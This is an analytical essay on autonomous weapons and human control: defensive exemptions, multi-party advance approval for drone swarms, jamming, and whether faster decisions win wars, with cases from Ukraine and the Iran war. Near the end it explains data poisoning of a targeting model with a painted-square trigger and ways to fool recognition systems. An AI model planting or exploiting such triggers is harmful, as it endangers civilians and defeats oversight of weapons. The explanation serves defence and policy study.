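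As far as published reports show, the 2023 text was still the latest public version in mid-November 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. In October, Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* cited the order and the existing definition but no new text. Rabechault and Zamora's *'A moral red line'?* still gave the US standard as "appropriate levels of human judgement" shortly before UN talks on such weapons began on 16 November.

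That evidence is weak, because there may be an unpublished revision. The Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Outsiders also know little about how the department applies the current rules, because it rarely discusses this, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Gallego's office published a request for the Pentagon to explain by 26 June how the new version would prevent autonomous systems from hitting US troops.

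The ordinary reviews that exempt weapons must pass are becoming faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September order on counter-drone weapons, under which legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, commanders should weigh delay as a risk, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The order does not change the rules for operational use, but a faster review gives testers less time to find a fault like Patriot's broad missile criteria before the weapon has standing permission to fire.

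### How far the exemption answers the speed objection

Emil Michael's example of a hypersonic missile is the easiest case for a defensive exemption. The target is an uncrewed weapon heading for the defender, and the interception takes place near whatever it threatens. Approvers can judge all of this in advance. They also give up little protection against a coup, because a gun mounted on a destroyer can't do what troops would do in one, such as surround a parliament.

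Michael's complaint that nobody can foresee every use applies to an exemption that lists weapons by name. An exemption that describes the situation (an uncrewed weapon, inbound, close to a defended place) covers both the hypersonic missile and the drone swarm, and would also cover missiles not yet built. Some new threat will probably still fall outside the description.

The exemption does not help a commander who wants to attack at machine speed. A state whose machines may only intercept could shoot down many missiles and still lose territory to a rival that finds and destroys targets faster.

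### Where defence becomes attack

The directive's wording does not clearly exclude crewed aircraft from its exemption, because a crewed aircraft is arguably materiel with people inside. The shootdowns of the Tornado and the Airbus are good reasons for a multi-party rule to exclude them from its own. Aircraft also tend to allow more time for approval. One flying at 250 metres per second takes almost seven minutes to cover 100 km, which is usually enough for any three of five approvers to answer. If the aircraft launches a missile before they answer, the defence can still fire at the missile. Exclusion does make defence harder, because stopping one bomber is easier than stopping the twenty missiles it carries. Shooting down aircraft over one's own territory raises further questions, which belong with the rules for using force at home.

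A launcher that has not yet fired may never do so, although striking it first is sometimes called defence too. It has people around it and usually stands on another state's soil, so a mistaken strike could start the war. Automatic return fire has a similar problem, because radar can trace a shell to the gun that fired it within seconds but cannot show whether the gun is beside a school. A state that wants to hit launchers quickly needs approval for that mission, with its own limits on area and targets.

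Loitering interceptors, drones that circle until an enemy drone appears, are harder to classify. They hit inbound weapons, as Phalanx does, but one flying at 180 km/h can end up 90 km from its starting point in half an hour. With different software, an interceptor that carries a camera and an explosive charge could dive on a lorry. Hindustan Times describes a Russian drone that flew into Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 with no radio link to an operator, chose its own target, missed, and killed three people. A drone that picks its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that follows a human choice, and investigators could tell what the Zaporizhzhia drone had done only because its computer was unencrypted.

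The greatest danger for a rule against coups comes from mobile defences on land. A gun that can hit a missile can also hit a crowd, and even if it never fires at people, it can protect those who have seized power. Suppose plotters occupy the capital with robot vehicles, and loyal troops send drones to stop them. The robots' defences would detect uncrewed weapons approaching a defended place and shoot them down under the standing permission. A ban on human targets would not prevent this, because the drones are materiel. The 2023 extension of the permission to uncrewed vehicles makes sense for a drone boat in the Red Sea, but it would also protect a robot army occupying a capital city.

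### Limits on the exemption

A state could keep the exemption narrow with limits such as these:

1. The defence may fire only at uncrewed weapons already in flight or under way towards a defended place. Crewed aircraft, people and launchers need separate approval.
2. Each permission names the ship or base that it protects and a maximum distance from it. Moving a land-based defence into or near the country's own cities needs fresh approval from several independent people.
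3. Interceptors that leave the permitted area or lose contact with their supervisor must break off and land or disarm themselves.
4. The permission expires after a set period, perhaps a week in wartime, unless the approvers renew it. The defence keeps working while they decide, but only for a short grace period.
5. Nobody can change the target criteria or load new software alone. The approvers, or technicians who answer to them, hold separate keys.
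6. A body outside the military chain of command receives a record of every firing and can suspend the permission.

Directive 3000.09 already contains parts of this. It requires weapons to stop or get an operator's input when they cannot stay within the intended time and area, and it requires officials to document why a system is exempt. But its exemption has no expiry date and gives nobody outside the department a say, so the directive guards against accidents better than against a commander who means to misuse the weapons.

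Letting standing permission expire carries a military risk, because an enemy could kill or cut off the approvers and wait for a ship's defences to lapse. The state could reasonably allow months between renewals for a warship at sea, since its Phalanx is little use to a plotter. A truck-mounted battery outside the capital is far more useful, so a few days would be safer there. Its crew could still fire at the next missile without asking anyone, but a plotter who captured the battery would soon need the approvers' help to keep it running.

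## Approving missions in advance, for swarms and lost communications

Attacks need a different arrangement from the standing permission that lets a ship shoot down missiles. Under advance approval, several people agree to a whole mission and its limits before it begins, and the machines then attack within those limits without further approval. The approvers may still take half an hour, but they do so before launch, which avoids a delay once a drone has found a target.

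Armies already direct human subordinates through mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, the constraints and the intended result, and leaves the method to them. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose extending this to machines, partly because continuous human control depends on a radio link that an enemy can break. They build on a paper by Devitt, who suggested "advanced control directives" that set out what a machine may do in a range of scenarios. Devitt modelled these on medical directives, in which patients decide on their treatment before they become too ill to be consulted.

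Their commander is a single person, whereas multi-party approval needs several signatures. The limits must also be more concrete than a statement of purpose, because machines can follow such a statement only in part, according to an assessment that Hepworth and colleagues cite. A lieutenant told to "stop the landing" knows not to attack the hospital ship, but a drone needs its limits listed.

### A swarm from request to expiry

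Suppose an enemy fleet is approaching a state's coast, and a naval commander wants to send 40 drones against it. The state has declared a danger zone at sea and warned merchant ships to leave. Five independent officials hold signing keys, and any three can approve the mission.

| Part of the approval | Terms in this example | Misuse or error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | Eight listed classes of warship | Attacks on ferries, lorries or people |
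| Area | The declared zone, minus a 3 km margin inside its edge | Sending the swarm over the state's own capital |
| Start and expiry | 18:30 to 21:30 | Reviving an old permission months later |
| Number of weapons | 40 drones with one warhead each | Using a small mission's approval for a large force |
| Recall | On a ceasefire, a surrender or the arrival of a civilian ship, by the commander or any one official | Continuing after the reason for the attack has gone |
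| Widening | Three officials must sign again | A commander rewriting the limits alone |

The commander sends his request at 18:00. The officials study the map and the target list, and one of them asks how the drones tell a frigate from a coastguard cutter. The third signature arrives at 18:25. A launch computer checks the signatures and loads the limits into the drones. In each drone, a separate chip checks every attack the targeting software proposes against those limits, and keeps the warhead unarmed if the attack falls outside them. The Modern War Institute recommends this kind of separation because an enemy who can deceive an AI model can often deceive the safeguards built into it.

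The drones take off at 18:30 and fly at 180 km/h to the zone 90 km away. They arrive at 19:00, and jamming soon cuts off 25 of them. All 40 can go on attacking the listed warships, since none needs further permission. At 19:20 a drone still in contact sends back pictures of two tankers refuelling the fleet. Tankers are not on the list, so the commander asks for a change of target type, and three officials sign it by 19:30. Any drone that is still in contact and has not yet attacked may now attack the tankers. The 25 without a link cannot receive the change and may attack only warships. At 21:30 the permission ends, and any drone still in the air disarms itself and ditches in the sea.

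The officials gave six signatures in all. Requiring three approvals for each attack would have meant 120 approvals, and the 25 jammed drones could not have transmitted a request for approval.

Slower approval still leads to looser limits. At 30 knots the fleet covers 23 km in the 25 minutes that approval takes, so the commander has to ask for a larger zone than he would need if he could launch at once.

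### Hold, tight and free

Air defenders have long used a simpler form of advance approval called a weapons control status. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at aircraft positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. A commander can set the rule for a hundred batteries with one word, so no crew has to ask before each shot. U.S. Air Force doctrine allows authority over these statuses to pass down to the tactical level, within conditions and limits that the air defence commander sets.

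A weapons control status mostly sets how sure the crew must be about a target. It does not by itself cap the number of shots, and it normally stays in force until somebody changes it. One commander can also loosen it alone, and multi-party approval is meant to divide that power. A state could require three officials to agree before a force goes from "weapons tight" to "weapons free", and let any one of them order it back to tight.

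That asymmetry matters more when messages can be lost. A battery that misses an order to tighten its rules may shoot down a friendly aircraft, while missing an order to loosen them only leaves it too cautious.

### When a weapon cannot ask

Jamming would defeat a rule requiring approval for each attack even if approvers answered instantly. A drone might circle for an hour above a stationary radar, giving five officials ample time to discuss the strike. But if jamming has cut the link, the drone cannot send them a picture or receive their answer, or even a recall order. Under such a rule, the enemy can prevent the attack with a transmitter.

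In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot described attacking what looked like a Russian tank 20 km away. He said his unit could not have hit it without the drone's own guidance.

Links also fail without enemy interference. According to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and steep dives sometimes turn the antenna away from the satellite. The operator can therefore lose contact just as the attack begins.

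Some units avoid jamming by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds in flight. This keeps a person in the loop, but the drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that he expected such drones to become more common.

Jamming can also undermine the limits of an advance approval, because a drone that has lost satellite navigation may be unable to determine whether it is inside its permitted area. Some Ukrainian drones compare camera images with stored satellite maps, but open sea has few features to match. The 3 km margin in the swarm example allows for errors in position, and a drone that cannot fix its position to within 3 km should not attack.

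### What Ukraine and Russia have fielded

In the most common arrangement, a person chooses the target and the machine finishes the attack. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot steers it, selects a vehicle and waits for a red flash that confirms the lock. He then lets go of the stick, and the drone flies the remaining distance, up to 500 metres, by itself. At 100 km/h, 500 metres takes 18 seconds. A person has approved the attack, but nobody can call it off if the link fails during that time.

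The best-known hit rates come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). It reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent, and that one or two drones can often do work that used to take eight or nine. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in high figures. No independent measurement appears to be public.

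The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In 2024 a Ukrainian official put the strike rate at 30 to 50 percent for most units and as little as 10 percent for new pilots, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The new rate is 3.5 to 8 times the 10 to 20 percent baseline, but 1.4 to 2.7 times the official's figure for most units. The pilot from the 110th Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, called it "raw, unfinished tech" that worked poorly against vehicles on rough ground.

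The figures measure how often a drone reaches its target once it steers itself. This is an argument for letting it finish an approved attack, but even the highest figures do not show that machines choose targets well.

Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, around 0.5 percent of the nearly two million it built. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that AI-enhanced drones still needed an operator's guidance and generally some communication. Trench Art dates large-scale AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for fixed-wing drones that strike farther behind the front.

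The longer-range drones come closer to advance approval. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles (160 km) away and let them find Russian military targets there (quoted in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). According to one unnamed defence source, Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in about three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Rozouvan gives no hit rate.

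Accounts differ on how much people still decide. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that all systems now in use keep a human in the loop to a considerable degree. Both he and Brown could be right if operators choose the area and pick individual targets whenever the communications link is working.

Ukraine had tried something similar in June 2025, when it smuggled drones to Russian air bases in lorries and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine says that some drones that lost their signal used AI to follow a planned route and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the place, the route and the type of target beforehand.

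Both sides have gone further. Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which cites a New York Times investigation. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the newspaper that Kyiv had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea. Russia has used the V2U, a drone that picks its own targets, since February 2025, and began AI-guided test flights of the cheap, mass-produced Molniya in May 2026.

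A Molniya drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, calls it fully autonomous, but operators had sent it to a specific petrol station and left its software to choose an aim point there, such as a propane tank. On the way, it clipped an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. Stricter limits on area or target would not have prevented the crash, though approvers could have refused to send an experimental drone into a city.

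Drones that are immune to jamming can still be stopped. Ukraine's General Staff claims to have stopped 7,225 of the 7,947 Molniya and Lancet drones that Russia launched between 29 October and 4 November 2026, or nearly 91 percent, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya" and "Lancet" drones*. The article does not specify how many of the drones had AI guidance.

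Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis drone, argued to NPR that human control is too slow, taking "minutes, hours and sometimes days". He has a commercial interest in this argument, although his own product still relies on a person to pick the target. Waiting days for approval before launch would harm an army whose targets appear and vanish within an hour. The delay would do less harm if officials had already approved attacks on that type of target in that area.

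### Where advance approval can fail

An approval for "any vehicle within 200 km for the next 30 days" leaves a commander nearly as free as having no approval rule. He has an honest reason to ask for it, since nobody knows exactly where a battle will go. But approvers can set default limits on targets, area and duration, and require a written reason for exceeding them.

Narrow approvals can also be dangerous in combination. Modern War Institute points out that an automated operation may consist of steps that each look harmless, so checking each step separately misses the combined result. Ten approvals of 40 drones each, for exercises in ten districts around the capital, would put 400 armed drones around the government. Approvers need to see a running total of the drones across all missions in effect, and capping that total would be safer still.

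The number of missions in a real war would test the officials' attention. Ukraine's 10,000 Hornets come to roughly 110 a day, which would make nearly three missions a day if they flew in swarms of 40. Five officials could review that many requests, but by the two-hundredth they might well be signing without reading. Rotating the officials would help, and so would making each renewal depend on a report of what the last mission hit.

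Facts can also change after a mission is approved. A warship may surrender, or a bus may pull in behind the lorry that a drone has chosen. A drone out of contact cannot learn of a surrender by radio, and it may not recognise one on camera. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who warns that an error during a 200 km solo flight could turn a drone into a threat to civilians or friendly troops. Advance approval is safest for targets that change slowly and look like nothing else, such as a frigate in a closed zone rather than a lorry on a public road.

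A drawback of expiry is that a permission may run out in the middle of a battle. The rule can forbid new attacks after 21:30 and still let a drone complete a dive that it began at 21:29. Officials can renew the permission early, but the renewal will not reach jammed drones. Expiry matters far more for ground robots or parked drones that can wait for weeks than for a drone with three hours of fuel, which will soon come down anyway. The weapons that can wait are also the ones that a plotter would most like to take over.

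Enemies will study the limits. Investigators recovered the Russian drones' terrain images and the list of objects they were trained to attack from the unencrypted computers in Zaporizhzhia. The defenders then propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. A fleet that captured a drone from the swarm example could learn the edge of the zone and the expiry time, and stay outside until 21:31. Encryption helps, as does loading each drone with only its own mission's limits and changing them between missions. However, the people who approve a mission must be able to see its limits in order to judge them.

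### Consent or objection

Everything so far assumes a consent rule, under which an attack cannot proceed until enough people have approved it. Under an objection rule, the commander announces an attack and may proceed after a fixed interval unless somebody objects. Human-on-the-loop control works this way for single engagements.

An objection rule with a two-minute window never delays an attack by more than two minutes, whereas waiting for three approvals out of five sometimes does. But officials may not object in time. If only one official opposes the attack and he takes two minutes on average to answer, he misses the window 37 percent of the time. Even if three of the five oppose it, all three miss the window 5 percent of the time, and an attack that a consent rule would have blocked goes ahead against the wishes of a majority.

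The two rules differ most when communications fail. If nobody can reach the officials, a consent rule stops new attacks and an objection rule lets them proceed. An enemy who jams the officials' links can therefore stop a state from launching new attacks only if that state requires consent. A domestic plotter would instead benefit from an objection rule, because he would need only to cut the officials' telephones for two minutes, whereas a consent rule would leave him without permission. The Modern War Institute favours systems that "fail toward inaction" because of the risk of accidents and unauthorised strikes, and the risk of a coup is another reason to favour them.

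The same choice applies to the drone's software after launch. Under a consent rule, the drone needs a regular signal to continue, so jamming will bring it down. If it instead continues until it receives a recall, it is under an objection rule, and its operators can't stop it when it is jammed, until it expires or runs out of fuel. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether control is meaningful if the supervisor of a drone fleet cannot intervene in real time. Any control over a jammed swarm comes from the terms that the officials signed, so those terms should specify what each drone does when its link fails.

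A workable compromise requires the officials' consent before launch and relies on recall afterwards. A drone that loses contact might finish an attack on a target that a person had already chosen, but pick a new one only if the officials had expressly allowed it. They could allow it for frigates in an empty sea and refuse it near a town. To guard against early jamming, the officials could sign some missions before the fighting starts, with short expiry dates, but a commander would then hold live permissions during a crisis.

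## Whether faster decisions and full automation win wars

Advance approval removes most of the delay from an attack, but some remains whenever a commander wants a new mission or wider limits. According to the defeat premise of the speed objection, that delay loses battles against an automated rival, and eventually the war. The idea that the faster side wins is much older than AI. The best evidence for it comes from air combat, while researchers who study land war give more weight to how armies use their forces.

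### The case for tempo

The Cipher Brief's argument relies on the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a theorist of war. In *Patterns of Conflict*, a briefing he gave in many versions from the 1970s onwards, Boyd argued that a side should go through this cycle faster than its enemy, so that the enemy keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. Suppose tanks break through a line at noon. The report reaches the defenders' headquarters at 12:45, and headquarters orders a counter-attack on the gap for 2:00, by which time the tanks are 30 km away. The next order is even further out of date, and eventually the defenders stop fighting as one army.

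Boyd drew partly on the Korean War, in which American F-86 jets fought Soviet-built MiG-15s. The MiG climbed better, but the F-86 gave its pilot a wider view and better controls, which let him switch manoeuvres sooner. American pilots claimed about ten MiGs for each F-86 lost. Later research puts the ratio much lower, perhaps below two to one, and many of the American pilots were better trained than their opponents. Boyd's other evidence consists of campaigns he picked to illustrate his idea, such as Germany's defeat of France in 1940. Cases chosen this way can't show how often the faster side loses, as Germany eventually did against the Soviet Union after outpacing its army in the summer of 1941.

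John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, extended the argument to machines in *On Hyperwar* (2017). They expected wars in which people take almost no part in the cycle. Their evidence is an imagined naval battle and a projection of where technology was heading. ARI, which wants the law to require a minimum of human involvement, accepts the milder claim that the side with the faster cycle has a "structural advantage".

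A better test took place in August 2020, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, matched a program from the company Heron Systems against an experienced F-16 pilot in five simulated gun fights. The program won all five, but it received its opponent's exact position throughout, which real sensors do not provide. A duel between two aircraft is also weak evidence of how automation would affect a campaign.

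### When approval becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a force takes 60 minutes to get from detecting a target to striking it, and approval accounts for six of them. Without approval the cycle takes 54 minutes, which makes it 1.11 times as fast. If automation cuts the other steps from 54 minutes to four, the cycle takes ten minutes with approval and four without. Dropping the same six-minute approval now makes the force 2.5 times as fast. In general:

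gain in speed = 1 + (approval time ÷ time for all other steps)

| Time for all other steps | Cycle with a six-minute approval | Cycle without approval | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 minutes | 60 minutes | 54 minutes | 1.11 times |
| 14 minutes | 20 minutes | 14 minutes | 1.43 times |
| 4 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 2.5 times |
| 1 minute | 7 minutes | 1 minute | 7 times |

The speed objection therefore gets stronger as automation spreads. If approval takes as long as before but the other steps shrink to four minutes, approval's share of the cycle rises from a tenth to three-fifths. Each time another step gets faster, commanders have a stronger reason to remove the approvers. A rule that caused only a small share of the delay when a legislature passed it could be the army's largest single source of delay ten years later.

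Skipping approval saves six minutes in every row, though, and whether that matters depends on the target. A bridge will still be there after ten minutes. A mobile launcher that drives off after eight minutes escapes the 60-minute force with or without approval, but it escapes the automated force only if that force has to wait for approval. Approval does the most harm in cases like this, where automation makes a strike possible but leaves little time to spare.

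The six minutes also matter only if they fall between detecting a target and striking it. If officials have already approved a mission against launchers in a certain valley, their approval adds no delay to strikes there. Slow approval also doesn't always mean fewer strikes. A panel that spends six minutes on each target, one at a time, needs 100 hours to review 1,000 targets, but five panels could finish in 20 hours. For buildings that analysts listed months earlier, the panels could finish every review before the war.

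### How armies use their forces

In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle argues that force employment, or how armies use the troops and weapons they have, explains why some attacks break through and others fail. Since 1918, he says, armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups while other units keep the enemy's heads down, and holding reserves well behind the front. New weapons do far more damage to armies that do these things badly than to armies that do them well.

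Biddle examines the German offensive of March 1918, Operation Goodwood (the British attack in Normandy in July 1944) and the 1991 Gulf War. He also uses statistics on twentieth-century wars and computer simulations of a 1991 tank battle. At Goodwood the British had many more tanks, control of the air and a huge opening bombardment, but a deep German defence stopped them after a few miles. In the simulations, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqi defenders prepared their positions properly, even though the Americans kept all their technological advantages.

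If Biddle is right, slow decisions do the most harm to an army that is already exposed. An army that has hidden its units and kept a reserve can lose a few units to a faster enemy and still respond. But his evidence predates cheap drones, which make it much harder to hide. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the fighting in Ukraine still fitted the older pattern, but AI guidance was not used there on a large scale until later. His theory also concerns land battles, so it gives less reason to think that a fleet could withstand slow decisions.

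*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, distinguishes prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which settles what matters. An AI may predict that a shape under a net is probably a launcher, but somebody must still judge how many civilian deaths, or how great a risk of a wider war, would be acceptable to destroy it. When the price of a good falls, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper cars raise the demand for petrol. Similarly, AI makes prediction easier, so good data and sound judgment become more valuable.

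They argue that full automation suits tasks with good data and settled aims, and becomes dangerous when the data are poor. They doubt that AI will bring quick robotic wars, because enemies will attack each other's data and confuse each other's aims. Their argument relies on economic theory, on how businesses have adopted AI, and on military examples, but it does not compare automated and unautomated armies in battle. It also does not settle when people should exercise their judgment. A crew that enters the firing rules for a missile defence exercises its judgment in advance, and one person could do that as well as five.

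### The opening of the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, without a vote in Congress, is a partial test of whether faster decisions win wars. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials said the Pentagon's task was to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. More than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours.

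AI helped prepare those attacks. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and lets staff manage targets from first intelligence to strike. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. According to press reports that ARI cites, Maven included Anthropic's Claude. People still reviewed the targets and ordered the strikes, so the war is evidence about faster preparation, not full automation.

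The opening did not paralyse Iran. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes an Army report that calls Iran's retaliation in the first hours the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War. The defenders intercepted most of it, but one drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March. Faster decisions would not have helped, because the defenders had not detected the drone.

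The political result is no clearer. An interim deal to end the war took effect on 18 June, when tankers sailed through the Strait of Hormuz and Washington said it had lifted its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026). The deal did not last. The New Indian Express' *Iran rules out talks with US until its seven conditions are met* reported that by late November Iran was refusing talks until Washington met its conditions, and that Iran said three tankers had struck mines in the strait. According to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*, President Trump said on 1 December that the United States no longer needed an agreement and would maintain its blockade as long as necessary, and the speaker of Iran's parliament said the strait would stay closed until the blockade ended.

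Trump considers the blockade effective, and it may yet force concessions. But a blockade works over months, and a few hours' delay in February would have made little difference to it. The fast opening produced neither the paralysis planners wanted nor a lasting settlement. A slower opening might have done worse, since Iran would have had more weapons left to fire back. The speed objection concerns a fully automated rival, which Iran was not, so the war shows only that a large advantage in speed can fail to end a war quickly.

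### What is known about the Minab strike

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, and some other counts are higher. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a public website and was labelled on online maps, according to Associated Press reporting in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026).

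The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Iran school strike. The Pentagon calls its investigation unfinished, although officials say the report has been almost complete for months. In October, Pentagon leaders planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Accounts of the findings therefore come from unnamed officials.

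Those officials say that American missiles hit the school because the target file still listed the site as a Guard facility. In 2019 an analyst had noticed changes there and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The order for an overwhelming first day then left less time to check targets. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated information, though the officials could not explain why. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the site.

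Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. According to the officials, Maven received a false description of the building, and the site then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. No published evidence shows that AI mistook a school for a base.

A United Nations fact-finding mission went further in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because US forces had acted recklessly and not merely negligently, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof at a criminal trial. The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who described an outdated file did not mention this intelligence,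 though both accounts could be true. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Haste was probably one of several causes. The file had been wrong for about nine years, so a slower week in February would have helped only if someone had used it to look at the building again. The officials do not know whether a civilian-harm review would have caught the mistake. But the school could not move and Washington chose the date, so the target did not require a quick decision. Several approvers could have examined it before the war without delaying the strike, though more people would then have known that an attack was coming. To find the error, they would have needed to check the satellite pictures or the school's website rather than rely on the file.

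Software can also do some of the checking. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag contradictions. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies.

### Accuracy under time pressure

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An approver may accept whatever the machine recommends, or distrust it when it is right.

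Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested both errors in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had either ten or seven seconds to look at a picture of an aircraft and decide from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could keep or change their own. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. These 702 were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

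In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. The AI was right in many of those trials. When it was wrong, the rates were an estimated 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, based on the study's statistical model. Cadets also responded more to the quality of the adviser than the public did. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when they heard that it had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when testing was still under way.

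Rejection of correct advice looked far more common, at 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. Those figures may be too high because the study counts keeping one's answer as rejecting the advice. Its 516 cadet trials seem to include cadets whose first answer already agreed with the AI, since there were about as many easier rounds with AI advice in total.

The results suggest that training can make approvers less gullible, although the cadets also differed from the public in other ways, and the two surveys were three years apart. The results do not show whether people make more mistakes when they decide faster, because everyone had a time limit and Kahn and colleagues do not compare the seven-second rounds with the ten-second ones. Nobody has published a curve showing how many more wrong targets a force hits for each minute it saves.

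### Deceiving an automated force

Boyd thought orientation, which means fitting observations into a picture of events, was the most important step in his cycle. If an enemy corrupts that picture, a force that moves through the cycle quickly can make many mistakes in a short time.

Older systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow rules that engineers wrote and can trace. Newer ones learn from examples, and ARI points out that they can fail without warning when conditions differ from those examples. A model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would do badly in Russia or Germany. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which US Marines tried to approach a robot that had learned to recognise people by watching them walk for days. The robot failed to detect the two Marines who somersaulted towards it, the two who hid under a cardboard box, and the one who disguised himself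 as a fir tree.

An enemy can also corrupt the training examples, which engineers call data poisoning. Suppose an army retrains its drones every month on video from the front. The enemy paints a small yellow square on hundreds of worthless lorries and lets the drones film them. If the people or programs that label the video mark those lorries as harmless, the next model may learn to ignore vehicles with a yellow square. The enemy then paints the same square on its launchers. Engineers can look for such patterns only if they suspect one.

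People are easy to fool as well. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an enemy position. He authorised fire, which wounded two Rangers. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped. He would still leave the decision to people in close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

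Automation spreads a mistake further, because a trick that works on one drone works on every drone with the same software. Ten thousand identical drones could make the same error within a minute. Using different models in different parts of the force would limit the damage. So would a pause for approval after the first strikes, if the approvers saw what those strikes had hit.

### When two automated forces react to each other

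Two automated forces could also drive each other into a larger fight than either government wanted. Suppose one side's machines fire an average of 0.8 shots for each shot they receive, and the other side's fire 1.5. Each full exchange then multiplies the firing by 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2. If an exchange takes ten seconds, one accidental shot grows into a volley of 38 in less than three and a half minutes (20 exchanges), even though the first side always fires back less than it receives. If the second side fired 1.1 shots instead of 1.5, the product would be 0.88 and the firing would die away. Neither side can work out the product beforehand, because each keeps its rules for returning fire secret.

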